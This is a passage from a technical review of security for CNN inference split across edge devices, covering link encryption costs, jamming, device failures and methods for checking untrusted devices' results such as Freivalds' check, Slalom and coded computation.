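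Each link should have its own key. If all four devices share one key and a Wi-Fi network, the owner of device 4 can read the 864 numbers sent to device 2. A chain of eight devices needs seven keys, or 28 if any two devices may have to communicate directly.

### Is encryption too costly?

Mehrafrooz and colleagues write that small devices usually leave their links unencrypted because encryption takes too much time and energy. They compare a MobileNet split across three devices with and without ASCON, an authenticated cipher for small devices that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has since made the basis of a standard. Device 1 runs the network up to layer 5, and device 2 continues to layer 20. They report that encryption increased processing time and energy use by a factor of 3 to 36. In their worst example, device 1 has a Cortex-A7, an older low-power processor, and its processing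 time rises from 0.122 to 4.432 seconds.

That increase is far larger than ASCON's published speed would suggest. If the paper numbers layers as the Keras software library does, device 1 sends 401,408 numbers. At four bytes each, that is 1,605,632 bytes, and encrypting them supposedly takes 4.31 seconds. The paper doesn't give a clock speed, but it cites eBACS, a public project that measures the speed of cryptographic software, as the source for its processing times. eBACS's *Implementation comparison* (2025) lists a Cortex-A7 board that runs at 900 MHz. At that speed, the cost per byte is:

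4.31 × 900,000,000 / 1,605,632 ≈ 2,416 processor cycles

ASCON's designers report in their code repository, *ascon c*, that Ascon-128 takes 46.5 to 51.6 cycles per byte for long messages on a Cortex-A7, about a fiftieth of the Leiden figure. A slow clock can't explain the gap, because the processor would have to run below 20 MHz.

The error may come from counting the fixed set-up time of a message once for every byte. In the same measurements, a one-byte message takes about 2,200 cycles, including set-up. Multiplying that by 1.6 million bytes gives 3.9 seconds, close to the Leiden result. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't show its calculation.

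The next table applies published speeds to the same feature map.

| Method | Processor | Cycles per byte | Time for the map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASCON, as implied by the Leiden paper | Cortex-A7, 900 MHz | 2,416 | 4.31 s |
| Ascon-128 | Cortex-A7, 900 MHz | 46.5 to 51.6 | 0.083 to 0.092 s |
| Ascon-128a, a faster variant | Cortex-A7, 900 MHz | 30.7 to 37.5 | 0.055 to 0.067 s |
| AES-256-XTS, for storage | Cortex-A7, 900 MHz | over 53 | over 0.094 s |
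| Adiantum, for storage | Cortex-A7, 900 MHz | 10.6 | 0.019 s |
| Ascon-128 | Cortex-A72, 1.5 GHz | 10.5 | 0.011 s |

The two storage figures come from *Adiantum* (2018), which presents a fast way to encrypt the disks of cheap devices. They don't include the tag that a link needs, but they show that this processor can encrypt data at reasonable speed. AES-128-GCM includes a tag, so it can be compared directly with ASCON. On the 900 MHz board, eBACS's *Test results for armeabi, berry2, crypto_aead/ascon128v1* (2026) gives a best time of 489,103 cycles for the version of ASCON that the Leiden paper cites. For AES-128-GCM, eBACS's *Implementation notes* gives 345,634 cycles, about 29% less.

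The lightest cipher can be slower than heavier ones, especially on chips with built-in AES instructions. On a small Intel core, eBACS's *amd64 alder2,little* reports 1.25 cycles per byte for AES-128-GCM and 9.2 for the lighter Ascon-128.

By the designers' figures, device 1 would take about 0.21 seconds with encryption instead of 0.122, which is 1.7 times as long, not 36 times. On a slow network, sending the map takes longer than encrypting it. The six Raspberry Pis in *Distributed Convolutional Neural Network Training on Mobile and Edge Clusters* (2024) used 100 Mbit/s Ethernet, which would need at least 0.128 seconds to send 1.6 megabytes.

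The computation needed for encryption is therefore not a general reason to leave links open. It can still matter for a battery-powered sensor or a system that has to process ten pictures a second, and device 2 does twice the work because it decrypts one map and encrypts another. The designer can reduce this work to a quarter by sending one byte per value, as does moving the split to layer 72, where the map has 100,352 numbers. In the LeNet chain, encrypting 864 bytes on a Cortex-A7 would take about 0.05 milliseconds.

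### What link encryption leaves open

The receiving device has to decrypt the feature map to compute the next layer. Link encryption therefore prevents eavesdroppers on the network from reading the map, but the receiving device's owner can still try to reconstruct the input image from it. A malicious device can also encrypt a false map with a valid authentication tag. Eavesdroppers can still see the sizes and timing of the messages.

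An owner who encrypts every link can ignore the Leiden ranking of splits and choose where to split the network based on what the device owners would learn.

Homomorphic encryption lets a device compute on numbers it can't read, but it still takes a lot of time and memory. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) reports an average of 8.86 seconds per picture for ResNet-20, a small network, on CIFAR-10, using 32 processor cores and 99 GB of memory. The system reaches that average by processing 512 pictures together, so the whole batch takes about 75 minutes. In *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration*, the trusted device was a Raspberry Pi, but the simulated edge server that worked on its encrypted data needed up to 46.6 GiB of memory, so small boards can't replace that server.

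### Jamming and lost messages

An attacker with a radio transmitter can disrupt a wireless link without any keys. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Model Partitioning and Resource Allocation*, simulated ten devices that each run the first layers of ResNet-18 and send the feature map to one server, with a jammer somewhere in the same 100-metre square. They define signal quality as

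φ = p·h / (pⱼ·hⱼ + σ²)

where p is the device's transmitting power, pⱼ is the jammer's, h and hⱼ measure how much of each signal reaches the server, and σ² is background noise. Sending S bits over a channel of bandwidth B takes S / (B·log₂(1 + φ)) seconds.

Under their settings, one jammer can slow transmission sharply. Suppose a device transmitting at 0.23 watts and a jammer transmitting at 1 watt are both 50 metres from the server. Without the jammer, the formula gives a speed of about 17.5 Mbit/s. With it, φ falls to 0.23 and the speed to 0.3 Mbit/s, so sending the 1.6-megabyte MobileNet map would take 43 seconds instead of 0.7.

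Jamming also corrupts the numbers that do arrive. Wu and colleagues fitted a curve of accuracy against signal quality (φ) for each of five cut points on CIFAR-10. At φ = 10, the curves give 74% for the first cut point and 20% for the fourth. At φ = 20, they give 94% and 88%. A designer who expects interference should test each cut under poor reception, because accuracy on a clean link doesn't predict accuracy on a poor one.

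The proposed defence jointly adjusts the transmitting power, where the network is cut and the server's computing time. It kept average accuracy above the required 80% even under strong jamming, but the delay increased. Only the scheme in which each device ran the whole network itself avoided the extra delay. These results come from simulations with one wireless hop per picture, whereas the LeNet chain has three links that a jammer could attack.

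With authentication, the receiver discards a corrupted feature map instead of classifying it, so jamming causes a missing answer where it might have caused a wrong one. For a security camera, a missing answer is usually better, as long as the system treats it as an alarm. The sender can resend the map, but this doesn't help while the jammer is still transmitting. Connecting the devices by cable does help, if they don't need to move.

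### When a device stops

A plain chain stops when any one device loses power, and a slow device delays every picture because each one has to pass through it. The owner can set a time limit for each device, but a malicious device can still delay every picture while staying just under the limit. A spare device helps only if it already has the weights or bitstream for the right layer ready to run.

Guo's RobustDiCE limits the damage in a within-layer split by spreading the important filters over the devices. It scores each filter by the size of its weights, its effect on the training gradients and how much the error grows without it. It then groups filters with similar scores and deals out each group among the devices in turn. A threshold from 0 to 1 sets how many filters are copied. At 0 every device gets all the filters, and at 1 none are copied.

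With one of four devices down, AlexNet classified 52.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly, VGG16 72.5% and ConvNeXt-Tiny 76.8%. The standard versions reach roughly 57%, 73% and 82% accuracy without a failure. Combining the three scores mattered most for the older networks. When Guo used only one score, AlexNet's accuracy fell to about 44% and VGG16's to 59% or 60%.

These results cover only devices that stop, not malicious ones that send false channels. Spreading the important filters evenly might help against an attacker who can knock out one device of their choice, because no device is a much better target than the others. However, each copy of a filter exposes more of the model to another device owner.

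### Attacks through the coordinator

A coordinator has to decide which device runs which layers. In the test system of Masud and colleagues, a server with a powerful graphics card directs two Raspberry Pis and runs part of the network itself. An attacker who took over such a server could send the first layers to an accomplice, place two colluding devices on either side of a layer the attacker wants to copy, or stop the service. The coordinator should therefore run on a machine the owner trusts. It should sign its assignments, and devices should refuse any without its signature.

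An honest coordinator can also make bad decisions if devices give it false information. Masud and colleagues measured how long each block of layers takes on each type of device, and planners use such measurements to choose where to split the network. In the simulation by Wu and colleagues, faster devices kept more of the work. No experiment in these papers includes a device that reports a false speed, but the likely effect is easy to work out for the LeNet chain.

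A device that reports a low speed would probably get the fully connected layers, which need only 4% of the multiplications. Those layers also produce the final scores, so the device's owner could change the network's answer to anything. A device that reports plenty of memory but modest speed might get conv3, which holds most of the weights but needs little computation. The coordinator can detect an exaggerated speed by timing a test job, but it can't distinguish a slow device from a fast one that deliberately delays its result.

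Wu and colleagues found that poor reception led devices to change their cut points as well as their power. An attacker might therefore also influence the plan by jamming honest devices, so that the coordinator gives their work to the attacker's own device, although Wu and colleagues did not test this.

Planners that move work as conditions change need a fixed privacy rule. *Predictive Rolling-Horizon Optimization for Commitment-Aware Model-Parallel Inference under Spatio-Temporal Edge Dynamics* (2026) presents such a planner, PROMISE, and uses reconstruction attacks on a Raspberry Pi cluster to compare how much information leaks at different cut points. If the leak depends on the cut, the owner should test every cut the planner may choose and forbid the ones that reveal too much.

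### Letting devices in

A device first needs an identity that others can't copy. This is usually a secret key inside a security chip, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which signs messages without releasing the key. The coordinator can use this identity to recognize the device, but a stranger's device can have a valid identity too. One person could also register ten devices and get several places in the chain, so the coordinator should limit places by owner. To do that, it needs a way to find out who owns each device.

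Remote attestation gives the coordinator evidence about the software on a device. When the device starts, it records a fingerprint of each program it loads. The coordinator sends a fresh random number, and the device's security chip signs it together with the fingerprints. The coordinator then checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software. The random number prevents the device from reusing an answer it gave before someone changed its software.

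Sen and Dasgupta point out that attestation adds network traffic, depends on reliable key management, and is hard to use everywhere because edge hardware varies. Attestation also has inherent limits. Approved software may contain a flaw that an attacker exploits after the check. An attested device may receive a false feature map and process it correctly. On an FPGA, a bitstream with a supplier's Trojan has the fingerprint the owner expects, because the owner approved that file.

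Firmware updates can undo these checks. Sen and Dasgupta warn that edge devices often go unpatched for long periods, and that a compromised update server can spread malicious code widely. Secure boot runs only software with a valid signature, so it would not block a malicious update signed with the manufacturer's stolen key. If all four devices get updates from the same server, one break-in there could give an attacker every weight in the network. Using four manufacturers avoids that, but the owner then has to keep up with four sets of updates.

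Random assignment makes it harder for a device to choose its position, but each new draw gives a malicious device another chance to get the one it wants. If the coordinator picks the first device at random from 20 candidates every day, a single malicious device has a 5% chance of being picked each day and a 79% chance of being picked at least once in 30 days. Each new position may also give it the weights of another part of the network. It is safer to reserve the most sensitive positions for trusted devices, draw once for the others and keep the result. A device that leaves and comes back should return to its old position, or it could keep rejoining until it gets the one it wants.

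## Checking the results of untrusted devices

A device can pass every test before deployment and start returning false feature maps a month later, so the owner also needs to check results while the system runs. A useful check has to take much less computation than the work it checks, because a trusted device that could recompute everything wouldn't need the other devices.

### Removing noise from a feature map

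Adeyemo and colleagues, whose *StAIn* attacks disturb one device's feature maps, also trained denoising filters to repair those maps before the next layer uses them. The filters brought VGG16's accuracy back to 80.5%, 67.6% and 79.1% under the three attacks. But they were trained on examples of the same three attacks, so these results apply to an owner who already knows which attack to expect. The filters would also have no noise to remove if the device replayed a feature map from another picture.

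### Recomputing a few filters

SHEATH, which Asif and colleagues first posted in September 2024 and later expanded, compares a device's output with a partial recomputation. A trusted device receives the same input as the untrusted one and runs a few of the same filters. It then calculates the mean squared error between its own feature maps and the matching maps from the untrusted device. In their tests, the error was exactly zero without tampering, so they treat any higher error as an attack.

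The table gives the detection accuracy when the attacker adds random noise. EdgeCNN is a small digit classifier that Asif and colleagues built for the tests.

| Network | 1 filter | 3 filters | 5 filters | Attacks missed with 1 filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, digits | 98.62% | 99.98% | 100% | 42 |
| EdgeCNN, digits | 95.13% | 98.91% | 99.87% | 150 |
| MiniVGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 89.83% | 98.45% | 99.89% | 370 |

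There were no false alarms. Using three filters instead of one cut the misses to 41% of their original number, and using five cut them to 3.3%. These figures come from the paper's chart. Its text sometimes attributes the chart's five-filter results to three filters.

Since any change to a checked map makes the error greater than zero, a miss presumably means that the noise fell only on unchecked maps. Consistent with this, detection on EdgeCNN rose from 96.60% when the noise hit 1% of the values to 99.98% when it hit 5%. The table therefore mostly measures how widely the noise was spread, but a real attacker can choose where to put it.

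#### The attacker can avoid fixed filters

The EdgeCNN layer under test has 64 filters. If the trusted device always checks the same five and the attacker finds out which, the attacker can change the other 59 maps without any risk. If the trusted device instead picks five at random for every picture and keeps the choice secret, the chance of detection depends on how many maps the attacker changes:

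| Maps changed, out of 64 | Chance of detection per picture |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 58.5% |
| 32 | 97.4% |
| 59 | all but certain |

Checking randomly chosen channels is especially good at detecting a replayed map, because replaying changes nearly every channel. In the LeNet chain, recomputing the output of just one of conv2's 16 filters would normally expose a replay. That takes 9,600 multiplications, a sixteenth of the layer's work.

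SHEATH's design makes random selection awkward, though, because its second module is trained to work with particular filters. When the first module detects an attack, the second discards the untrusted device's output and predicts the missing maps from the ones the trusted device computed. On EdgeCNN, it predicted 59 maps from five, and using a different set of five would require a different predictor.

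#### Is the untrusted device still needed?

With the recovery module, EdgeCNN classified 97.55% of the digits correctly, compared with 98.87% when nobody tampered. Accuracy with recovery was the same however strong the added noise was, which makes sense if the recovery uses nothing from the untrusted device. But if the trusted device can run the layer this well alone, it isn't clear why the owner should involve an untrusted one.

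Saving time is one possible reason. Detection took 0.203 seconds, and running a full duplicate of the layer took 0.278. When SHEATH also had to recover the maps, the total was 0.667 seconds. By these figures, SHEATH is faster on average only if fewer than about 16% of pictures trigger a recovery:

(0.2784 − 0.2033) / 0.4632 = 0.162

The duplicate also gives the exact feature maps, so no accuracy is lost. The recovery module doesn't save memory either, since it used slightly more than the duplicate.

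The timings are hard to interpret. In another test in the same paper, detection added less than 2 milliseconds to EdgeCNN's total of 2.06 seconds, which doesn't fit with a detection time of 0.203 seconds. All the tests ran on one laptop processor that simulated the edge devices. The case for recovery may be stronger for larger networks. On VGG10, the recovery module took about 15 milliseconds and accuracy fell by 0.69 percentage points, but the paper doesn't give the time a duplicate would take.

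#### Two bad devices in a row

SHEATH needs a correct input to recompute from. If devices 2 and 3 are both untrusted, device 4 can check device 3 only against the map that device 2 sent, which may be false. Asif and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest not placing untrusted devices next to each other.

The LeNet chain has this weakness when the owner runs devices 1 and 4 and outsiders run devices 2 and 3. The owner can fix it by having device 2 send its output back to a trusted device, which checks it and passes it on to device 3. This adds one message of 256 values per picture.

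### Learning what normal feature maps look like

A server that receives feature maps may not have the sender's input, in which case it can't recompute the maps to check them. Yousefi and Debroy's *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) describes a detector for this case, designed for attacks that replace a feature map with one made by a variational autoencoder.

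The detector also uses an autoencoder. During an initial period that the owner assumes is free of attacks, the autoencoder learns to compress genuine maps to 128 numbers and reconstruct them. The detector then measures each map's reconstruction error and how far its compressed form lies from the usual range. Both should be larger for a map that differs from the training maps.

Radio interference can have the same effects on a genuine map. In one test, a detector that used only these two measurements wrongly flagged 0.4% of genuine maps on a clean link and 30.1% on a noisy one.

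Interference tends to come in bursts that change a few values a lot, whereas the attack changes the whole map. Yousefi and Debroy therefore add two statistics that a few extreme values barely affect. These are the median of the errors between the original map and the expanded one, and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the errors from their own median. For errors of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 100, the mean is 21.6, but the median is 2 and the median absolute deviation is 1. A one-class support vector machine, which needs only genuine examples for training, then draws a boundary around the normal combinations of all four measurements.

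The attacker made each false map by mixing in 80% of another map. The next table gives the results as AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen false map as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Network and cut point | Moderate noise | Severe noise | Extreme noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19, layer 20 | 0.815 | 0.555 | 0.465 |
| AlexNet, layer 3 | 0.916 | 0.953 | 0.705 |
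| AlexNet, layer 10 | 0.770 | 0.567 | 0.527 |
| MobileNet, layer 20 | 0.838 | 0.819 | 0.619 |
| MobileNet, layer 40 | 0.830 | 0.981 | 0.943 |

On VGG19 under severe noise, the detector was almost perfect at layers 12, 16 and 18, scoring at least 0.994, but close to chance at layer 20. Layer 20 is also where this attack produced its most confident wrong answers, and a better forged map is harder to detect. Some scores improved as the noise got worse, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

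Checking one map took 6.5 to 47 milliseconds on a server with a graphics card, and each cut point needs its own trained detector. These requirements are reasonable for an edge server but not for a microcontroller.

In the tests, 30% of the maps were false. In a real system, where attacks are rare, most alarms could be false even on a clean link. On such a link, the simpler detector had a 0.4% false alarm rate and a 94.5% detection rate. If one map in 1,000 were false, then out of 100,000 maps it would find about 94 of the 100 false ones and raise about 400 false alarms.

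A more basic limitation is that the detector flags maps that seem abnormal, and a replayed map of an empty corridor is normal. The attacker in these tests also didn't know about the detector. One who did could build a copy of it and adjust the forged maps until they passed.

### Random spot checks

Cereda, Giusti and Palossi tested secret, random checks on a real device in *Secure Deep Learning-based Distributed Intelligence on Pocket-sized Drones* (2023). Their 27-gram drone follows a person, and a laptop on the same Wi-Fi network does most of the computing. The drone runs the first and last layers of the neural network. The middle consists of separate branches that all receive the same input, and the laptop runs every branch for each picture.

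The drone also runs one branch, chosen with a cryptographic random number generator so that an attacker can't predict the choice. It compares its result with the laptop's, bit for bit. If they match, the drone uses all the laptop's results. If they don't, it can switch to a much smaller network that runs entirely on board. It also uses this network if someone jams the Wi-Fi.

An attacker who wants to stay hidden does best to alter only one branch. With N branches, the drone then has a 1 in N chance of noticing on each picture. After t pictures, the chance that it has noticed at least once is

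1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵗ

With four branches and one altered throughout, ten pictures give 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

Cereda and colleagues chose eight branches, which reduces both the drone's work and the chance of detecting an attack in each picture. They report a 95% chance of detecting an attack within two seconds. By the formula, this takes 23 pictures, or more than 11 per second. But they give the system's top speed as about 8 pictures per second, which would make the chance 88%. Either chance is good enough for a drone that reacts by hovering in place, as it did within one second in a demonstration flight.

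The method works for the drone because a single false result does little harm, so the attacker has to keep tampering to steer it. The method would be much less useful for a medical scanner, where one false result could lead to the wrong treatment and would have a one in eight chance of being noticed.

With eight branches, a device gets away with seven false results on average before the check exposes the next one, whether it tampers with every picture or one in a thousand. The check limits the harm only if the owner then stops using the device, because otherwise the attacker can try again indefinitely. In the demonstration, the drone trusted the laptop again as soon as the false results stopped. Asif and colleagues likewise prefer correcting a device's output to removing the device, because removal interrupts the service.

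The LeNet chain has no separate branches, but the owner can choose between two similar checks for conv2:

- **Recompute one random filter for every picture.** This costs 6% of the layer's work. It almost always exposes a replayed map, but has only a 6% chance of noticing a change to one channel.
- **Recompute the whole layer for a random tenth of the pictures.** This costs 10% on average. It detects any change to a picture it covers, however small, but misses nine out of ten replays.

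For a security camera, the first method works better against the easiest attack. With either method, the device must send its result before it learns which filter or picture the owner will check.

### When honest devices disagree

The drone's bit-by-bit comparison works because both computers use fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed scale. Most neural network software uses floating-point numbers, which can give different results on different hardware because each sum is rounded and the hardware may add the numbers in a different order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1.

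Rounding differences between devices are a problem for any check that compares two results, including a majority vote among three devices. SHEATH's threshold of zero would raise constant false alarms if the two devices rounded differently, and Asif and colleagues list floating-point precision among SHEATH's limitations.

The owner can allow a small difference but needs to know how large it should be. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of setting this tolerance for each operation in a network. One is a mathematical bound on the worst possible rounding error. The other comes from running the network on several types of graphics card and recording how much the results differ. For the language models and other transformers tested, the measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter. Attacks that made the largest changes allowed never succeeded under the measured tolerances,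 but up to 2.4% succeeded under the mathematical bounds on one language model. The tests also included ResNet-152, a large CNN.

TAO uses these tolerances to settle disputes. A device runs the network and publishes a fingerprint of its result. Anyone who doubts the result can challenge it after rerunning the network. The two sides then divide the network into parts, find the first part where they disagree, and divide that part again. With 512 operations and eight parts per round, three rounds narrow the dispute to one operation. A small committee, most of whose members must be honest, repeats only that operation.

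Checking this way takes little computation when nobody objects, but somebody has to rerun the network to notice a false result. Settling a dispute also takes time, and the design assumes that the weights are public. It therefore suits a market for rented computing better than a camera that needs an immediate answer. An easier solution for the owner of a chain of FPGAs is to make every device use the same integer format.

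#### Two copies instead of three

With an exact number format, the owner can replace three copies of each part with two and a trusted referee. The system continues if the two results match, and otherwise the referee recomputes that part. If each device independently has a 5% chance of being bad, both copies of a part are bad with probability 0.05², or 0.25%, and the chance of this happening in at least one of four parts is about 1%. That is lower than the 2.9% for three copies, and it takes eight devices instead of twelve, plus the referee.

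The saving depends on the referee having enough memory and time to run any part. A malicious device can also force the referee to recompute results for every picture, so the owner should replace a device that loses a dispute. As with three copies, two boards that run the same supplier's bitstream will agree on a wrong result.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

In 1977, Rusins Freivalds published a way to check a matrix product that takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication. It applies to CNNs because a convolution can be written as a matrix product. At each of its 64 positions, conv2 multiplies a patch of 150 input numbers by 16 filters of 150 weights each. If the patches are the rows of a matrix X and the filters are the columns of a matrix W, the layer's sums are the entries of Y = XW.

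Here is a smaller layer with two positions and two filters of two weights each:

- Patches: (2, 1) and (0, 5)
- Filters: (1, 3) and (2, 4)
- Correct sums at the first position: 5 and 8
- Correct sums at the second position: 15 and 20

Suppose the device returns 21 instead of 20. The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3, and mixes the filters in those proportions:

1 × (1, 3) + 3 × (2, 4) = (7, 15)

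It applies this mixed filter to both patches and gets 2×7 + 1×15 = 29 and 0×7 + 5×15 = 75. It then mixes the device's sums in the same proportions, which gives 5 + 3×8 = 29 and 15 + 3×21 = 78. The values for the second patch, 75 and 78, don't match, so the device's result is wrong.

The check would have missed the error if the second random number had been 0. In general, if the checker picks each random number from M possibilities, a wrong result passes with probability at most 1/M, however the device chose its errors. A correct result always passes. Repeating the check with new random numbers multiplies the probabilities, so if M is a million, a wrong result passes two checks with probability at most one in a trillion.

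For conv2, mixing the filters takes 2,400 multiplications, applying the mixed filter takes 9,600, and mixing the outputs takes 1,024. The total of 13,024 is 8.5% of the 153,600 needed to compute the layer. The check takes 3,424 more multiplications than recomputing a single filter, but it detects a change to any of the 16.

#### Slalom

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) uses Freivalds' check to speed up networks that run in an enclave. The enclave sends every convolution and fully connected layer to a fast but untrusted graphics card and checks the results. It runs the activation functions itself because the check works only for weighted sums. The operations that remain in the enclave make up about 1.5% of VGG16's computation.

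Because the weights don't change, the enclave can do most of the checking work in advance. It draws a secret random number for each output of a layer, then uses these numbers and the weights to calculate a number for each input. For each picture, it multiplies the inputs and outputs by their stored numbers, adds up each set, and compares the two totals. For conv2, this takes 864 + 1,024 = 1,888 multiplications, or 1.2% of the layer's work.

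Fully connected layers need this preparation. *Maverick* (2026) points out that Freivalds' check saves nothing on a single product of a matrix and a vector, which is what such a layer computes for one picture. Conv3 in the LeNet chain has the same form. Checking it with fresh random numbers would take more than the 30,720 multiplications needed to compute the layer. With stored numbers, the check takes 256 + 120 = 376 multiplications.

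Tramèr and Boneh converted inputs and weights to whole numbers and did the arithmetic modulo a prime just below 2²⁴, which lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%. With two checks per layer, a wrong result from the graphics card had less than one chance in 22 billion of going undetected in a 50-layer network. VGG16 processed up to 20 times as many images per second as it did when run entirely inside the enclave. MobileNet, which does less work per layer, processed 3.6 to 6.4 times as many.

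The drawback is that the enclave and the graphics card exchange more than 50 megabytes for each picture that VGG16 classifies. This is practical inside one computer, but the transfer would take at least four seconds over 100 Mbit/s Ethernet.

For LeNet the traffic is small. Suppose one trusted device runs conv1, the fully connected layers and all the activation and pooling steps, and gives conv2 and conv3 to outsiders. Each outsider returns its result to the trusted device for checking:

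| | Plain chain | Outside work with Freivalds' check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values sent per picture | 1,240 | 2,264 |
| Multiplications done by outsiders | 184,320 | 184,320 |
| Multiplications for checking, done twice | none | 4,528 |
| A replayed or altered result from conv2 or conv3 | passes unnoticed | fails the check |

The traffic nearly doubles, partly because device 2 has to send its 1,024 sums instead of the 256 values left after pooling. In return, the trusted device hands over 65% of the network's multiplications and does less than 2% extra to check them. The check works the same whether a false sum comes from a malicious owner, a supplier's Trojan or a hardware fault. Two bad devices in a row aren't a problem either, because the trusted device checks everything that passes between them.

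#### Hiding the input as well

Slalom can also hide the feature map from the device that processes it. Before sending a map x, the trusted device adds a random number to every value, modulo the prime. The resulting array looks completely random to the receiver. A layer f without its activation function is linear, so the trusted device can remove the effect of the random array r afterwards:

f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x)

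This adds the randomness that makes a Shamir share safe, which an ordinary feature map lacks. The device that runs conv2 would learn nothing about the digit from its input, but it would still have the layer's weights.

The trusted device must calculate f(r) in advance, using a new r for every picture, and each calculation takes as much work as running the layer. The method therefore only moves work to a quieter time. A doorbell camera that is idle most of the day could prepare thousands of random arrays overnight, but a camera that films continuously would gain nothing. With both hiding and checking, Slalom was 4 to 11 times as fast as the enclave alone.

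#### Conditions for a valid check

The device must not be able to fit its errors to the random numbers used in the check. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes an optional check that fixes the claimed result before drawing the secret numbers. Slalom draws them earlier but never reveals them. Reusing the same numbers for n checks multiplies the chance of missing an error by at most n, so after a million checks at Slalom's settings the chance is about one in a million.

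The standard check needs exact whole-number arithmetic, and the device has to return its sums before rounding them. For a language model that uses floating-point numbers, *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) instead draws the random numbers from a bell curve and accepts small differences, up to a tolerance based on honest runs. This weakens the guarantee. When *Kernel Contracts* (2026) tested a tolerance-based check, the chance of detecting a single altered number depended on the size of the change. The relative overhead of checking also fell as matrices got larger, so small networks such as LeNet benefit least.

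### Adding redundancy with a code

In coded computation, the owner gives each device a different combination of the inputs instead of having several devices repeat the same work. Suppose a convolution's input has two pieces, a and b, and four devices that all have the layer's filters process a, b, a + b and a + 2b. Because the convolution is linear, the correct results combine in the same way. If the results for a and b at one position should be 5 and 8, the four devices should return 5, 8, 13 and 21.

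If one device doesn't respond, the other three are more than enough to recover both pieces' results. If the second device returns a false result of 9, the owner can identify it. The first and third results imply that b's result is 13 − 5 = 8, and the fourth is consistent with this, since 5 + 2×8 = 21, so the second is the only one that doesn't match. A majority vote would need six devices instead of four to protect both pieces against one false result.

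If any k of the n results are enough to recover the output, the code can correct up to (n − k)/2 false results, rounded down, even if the devices that return them cooperate.

Most systems for CNNs use such codes only against slow or failed devices. Liu, Huang and Tang (2025), in *CoCoI*, divided each large convolution among Raspberry Pi 4B computers and used the first k results to arrive. This made the network up to 34.2% faster than systems without coding when some devices were slow or failed. A main device did the encoding, decoding and activation functions but could leave most of the work to the others, because convolutions took more than 99% of the time on these computers. *Flexible Coded Distributed Convolution Computing for Enhanced Straggler Resilience and Numerical Stability* (2024) reports that convolutions account for over 90% of the multiplications and additions in common CNNs.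 CoCoI doesn't check for false results. To do so, it would have to wait for more than k devices, which would make it slower.

Activation functions are the main obstacle to coding several layers at once. ReLU turns −3 and 5 into 0 and 5, which add up to 5, but it leaves their sum, 2, unchanged. *Robust Berrut-Approximated Coded Computing via Discrete Cosine Transforms* (Borah and Harshan, 2026) deals with this by accepting approximate results. Its scheme fits a smooth curve through the devices' answers and uses the curve to estimate the results the owner wanted. Borah and Harshan choose the points on the curve so that honest answers nearly follow a known error-correcting code, which lets the owner locate and correct false ones. An earlier scheme of this type, ApproxIFER, could locate false answers only if their number was known in advance, and it discarded them instead of correcting them.

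Because the method is approximate, the owner can't tell a slightly falsified result from normal error, just as with floating-point tolerances. To get exact results, the owner has to encode one layer at a time and send the data back to a trusted device after each layer.

Coding also removes the main benefit of a split, because every device in CoCoI has all the filters of the layers it helps to compute, so a single untrusted device can copy them. The mixtures don't hide the picture either, since two of the devices in the example above receive their pieces unchanged.

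### Enclaves

An enclave prevents a device's owner from changing the program that runs in it. Remote attestation lets the other devices confirm which program the enclave has loaded before they send any data. If every part of the network runs in an enclave and the enclaves encrypt the links between them, the owner of a middle device cannot read or replace the feature maps. The network runs at the enclaves' speed and does not repeat any computation.

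Elgamal and Nahrstedt built such a chain in Serdab, mainly to keep video private. They assume that the company running the hardware wants to steal data but has no incentive to return false results. Attestation still gives some protection against false results, because it would reveal if the company had replaced the program. Their enclaves had only 128 megabytes of protected memory, less than a quarter of the size of VGG16's weights. Beyond that limit, the processor has to encrypt data and move it to ordinary memory, which is slow.

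Enclaves replace trust in the device's owner with trust in the processor's manufacturer. Yao and colleagues criticise them for this and for side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing. A flaw in one manufacturer's enclaves could expose every device in the chain. Like attestation, an enclave doesn't help against a Trojan in an approved program. It also doesn't protect a circuit on an FPGA next to the processor, or stop the owner from switching the device off.

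Cryptographic proofs of correct computation avoid the need for trusted hardware, but they are too slow for small devices. Tramèr and Boneh estimated that one such system from 2017 was at least 200 times slower than an enclave. In 2025, Yao and colleagues still described proofs for realistic networks as orders of magnitude too slow.

### Choosing a check

Freivalds' check with stored secrets is the best choice for most split CNNs if the trusted device can handle the extra messages and the network uses whole numbers. It takes little computation, and its guarantee holds for every false sum, whatever the attack. If the trusted device can't take over the activation functions, a random spot check is easier, provided the system can tolerate a few false answers. The overheads in the table are for conv2 where a LeNet figure is available.

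| Check | Works against | Fails against | What the owner needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denoising filters | Attacks like those in its training | Replayed maps, new attacks | Examples of the attacks, a small extra network |
| The same few filters every time | Faults and noise spread over the whole map | A device that knows which filters, two bad devices in a row | A trusted device with the correct input |
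| One secret random filter per picture | Replayed maps, repeated tampering | A single change to one channel | 9,600 multiplications per picture, identical arithmetic |
| Learned detector | Generated maps, mostly at shallow cuts | Replayed maps, heavy interference at some deep cuts | A server, genuine maps for training |
| Freivalds' check with stored secrets | Any false sum, whatever the cause | Errors in activation or pooling, if an untrusted device runs them | 1,888 multiplications per check, whole numbers, more traffic |
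| Two copies and a referee | One bad copy | Copies with the same Trojan or the same owner | Twice the devices, a trusted device that can run any part |
| Three copies and a vote | One bad copy | Copies with the same Trojan or the same owner | Three times the devices, a trusted voter with little computing power |
| Coded computation | Up to (n − k)/2 false results | More liars than that, copying of the weights | Spare devices, a trusted device to encode and decode |
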